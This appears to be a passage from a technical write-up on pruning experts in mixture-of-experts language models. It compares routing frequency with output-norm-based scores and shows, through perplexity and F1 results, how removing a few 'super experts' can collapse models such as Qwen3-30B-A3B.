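An expert can produce large outputs without being vital. Some experts in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B also produce extreme values, but no attention layer comes after them. Skipping three of these experts raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71. A score based on output norms could therefore overrate them, although keeping a few unnecessary experts does little harm.

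### How often the router selects them

In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) measured the load of super experts on a task where models label abusive online comments. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these experts received between 0.1 and 1.3 times an even share of tokens. An expert that processed one token per comment would be at about the low end of this range. A comment with its instruction averaged 153 tokens, so that expert would process 0.65% of tokens, compared with 6.25% under an even load.

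Frequency can therefore undervalue an expert that processes few tokens but has a very large output on one of them. Suppose such an expert processes 20 tokens of a 2,048-token text, with an output norm of 700 on the first token and 2 on each of the others. An ordinary expert processes 128 tokens, with an output norm of 2 on each. The ordinary expert has 6.4 times the frequency, but the rarely used expert has a larger summed output norm (738 against 256) and a larger mean output norm (36.9 against 2). Pruning by scores that include output norms would keep the rarely used expert, while pruning by frequency might remove it.

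The two super experts in GPT-OSS-20B each received about three times an even share of the load, but deleting both had little effect on the same task. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong labels, changed from 0.631 to 0.660. This is probably because each attention head in this model has a learned option to attend to no token, so it depends less on the first token. Load was a misleading guide to removal in this comparison, since deleting the less-used super experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B left that model unable to give readable answers.

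### Pruning with and without the super experts

Aleksandrov and colleagues also pruned the models by frequency. They first adapted each model to the labelling task in three ways without changing its weights. GEPA rewrites the instruction, prompt tuning places learned vectors before the text, and prefix tuning adds learned vectors to the attention in every layer. For each version, they counted how often each expert was used on 500 comments, blocked the least-used half of the experts in every layer, and tested the model on 2,000 other comments. The router could choose replacements from the remaining experts.

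These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. About a third of the comments have no correct label, so a model that gives no readable answers still has an F1 score of 0.330.

| Version | Assignments removed | Super experts removed | F1, all experts | F1, half the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 5.8% | 2 | 0.466 | 0.575 |
| GEPA | 2.0% | 1 | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Prompt tuning, 100 vectors | 11.4% | 1 | 0.833 | 0.814 |
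| Prompt tuning, 200 vectors | 10.9% | 2 | 0.816 | 0.330 |
| Prompt tuning, 500 vectors | 12.3% | 1 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Prefix tuning, 100 vectors | 5.9% | 1 | 0.836 | 0.815 |
| Prefix tuning, 200 vectors | 6.0% | 2 | 0.802 | 0.611 |
| Prefix tuning, 500 vectors | 5.5% | 3 | 0.805 | 0.330 |

The share of assignments removed does not explain the damage. Prompt tuning with 500 vectors lost 12.3% of its assignments and hardly changed, while prefix tuning with 500 vectors lost 5.5% and stopped giving readable answers. The number of super experts removed is a better guide. When the pruning removed one, F1 fell by at most 0.021. When it removed two, the result varied widely. (With the original instruction, F1 rose, but the proportion of comments with exactly the right labels fell from 21.1% to 16.7%.)

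Comparing versions cannot prove that blocking the super experts caused the collapses, because the versions differ in other ways. The researchers therefore repeated the pruning on the two collapsed versions, but kept the super experts and blocked the same number of other experts instead. F1 recovered from 0.330 to 0.803 with 200 prompt vectors and to 0.768 with 500 prefix vectors. In the first case, only two of the 3,072 blocked experts had changed. This recovery is strong evidence that blocking the super experts caused the collapse. It also shows that frequency was a reasonable guide for choosing nearly all the other experts to block on this task.

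An expert's importance also depends on how engineers adapt the model. One prefix with 500 vectors, trained with a different learning rate, suppressed the extreme outputs of all three super experts. Deleting these experts then lowered F1 only from 0.807 to 0.803, although they were essential in most other versions.

Pruning by frequency can still damage a model at high pruning levels, even when super experts are kept. When the researchers blocked three quarters of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts, five of the eight versions gave no readable answers. The other three kept at least one super expert and gave readable answers, but their F1 scores were only 0.383 to 0.450. In GPT-OSS-20B, blocking half the experts lowered F1 by between 0.009 and 0.286, even though both super experts remained in all but one version. With 100 prompt vectors, 42% of the answers became unreadable.

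### When frequency is good enough

Li and Xu provide the best support for frequency as a guide to removal. Their own score measures how much subtracting an expert's weighted output changes the token's vector after the next rescaling step. They square this change and average it over all calibration tokens, including those not routed to the expert, so the score equals the expert's exposure times its mean squared effect per use. This has the same form as the exposure formula for loss.

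They compared this score, which measures each expert's effect on the token's vector, with plain frequency, deleting the same number of experts from every layer. With half the experts deleted, their score gave lower perplexity in all three models tested, and the largest difference was in OLMoE (32.5 against 49.1 for frequency). With a quarter deleted, frequency was about as useful as their score, which was better only in Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B (8.27 against 8.50). In Qwen3-30B-A3B, frequency did at least as well as their score, which raised perplexity only from 9.14 to 9.43.

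Li and Xu also report very poor results for REAP, including a perplexity of 871 for OLMoE with a quarter of its experts deleted. This is not a fair test of REAP against frequency, because the comparison allowed the published methods to delete different numbers of experts from different layers. In another of their tests, varying the number between layers gave OLMoE perplexities above 2,300, whereas deleting half the experts in every layer kept perplexity in the tens. When the same number of experts was deleted from each layer, a score similar to REAP did better than Li and Xu's own score in ERNIE.

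Other recent methods use routing statistics as one of several inputs. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, keep the experts whose average outputs together cover as many of the directions in the layer's expert outputs as possible. Router weights determine how much each original expert's direction counts. The method can therefore keep an expert with a small weight if its output helps reconstruct those of experts with larger weights. The paper reports better average results than earlier methods when either a quarter or half of the experts are deleted.

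Their measurements also suggest why moderate pruning can be harmless. They computed an effective number of independent directions among the experts' average outputs. The formula is exp(H), as for load, but it replaces load shares with the squared singular values of the outputs, which measure the strength of each independent direction. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, this number was at most about 65% of the number of experts in any layer. If many experts overlap, pruning by even a rough score can often remove one that others can replace, particularly in the early layers, where ablations also found much redundancy. But these averages cover all tokens, including ones the router would never send to the expert, so two experts with similar average outputs may still differ on the tokens they process.

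A large number of experts does not guarantee that a model can be pruned safely by frequency. Kimi K2 has 384 experts per layer, three times as many as Qwen3-30B-A3B, but frequency-based pruning damaged it far more. An engineer would have to test a model's redundancy instead of inferring it from the number of experts.

Pruning by frequency also needs calibration data close to the intended use. Li and Xu calibrated and measured perplexity on different parts of the same Wikipedia collection, and Aleksandrov and colleagues used comments from the same task, so both studies tested frequency under favourable conditions. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on coding data and deleted a quarter of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts by frequency, coding accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on general multiple-choice questions fell from 72.1% to 60.0%. With REAP, it fell only to 66.5%. When they calibrated on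 general web text instead, coding accuracy collapsed for every method they tested, in several cases to zero.

Pruning by frequency can still delete a super expert, and whether it does depends on the text as well as the model. The super experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B are the same on web pages, mathematics and code, but their frequency ranks can change. Li and Xu report a smaller gap between the two scores for this model than for OLMoE, so its perplexity must have been below 27 after half its experts were deleted by frequency on Wikipedia text. Su and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 60 after skipping only the three super experts, so pruning by frequency probably kept at least one of them on the Wikipedia text. To protect super experts when pruning by frequency, an engineer can record each expert's largest output value during calibration and keep the few experts with extreme values.
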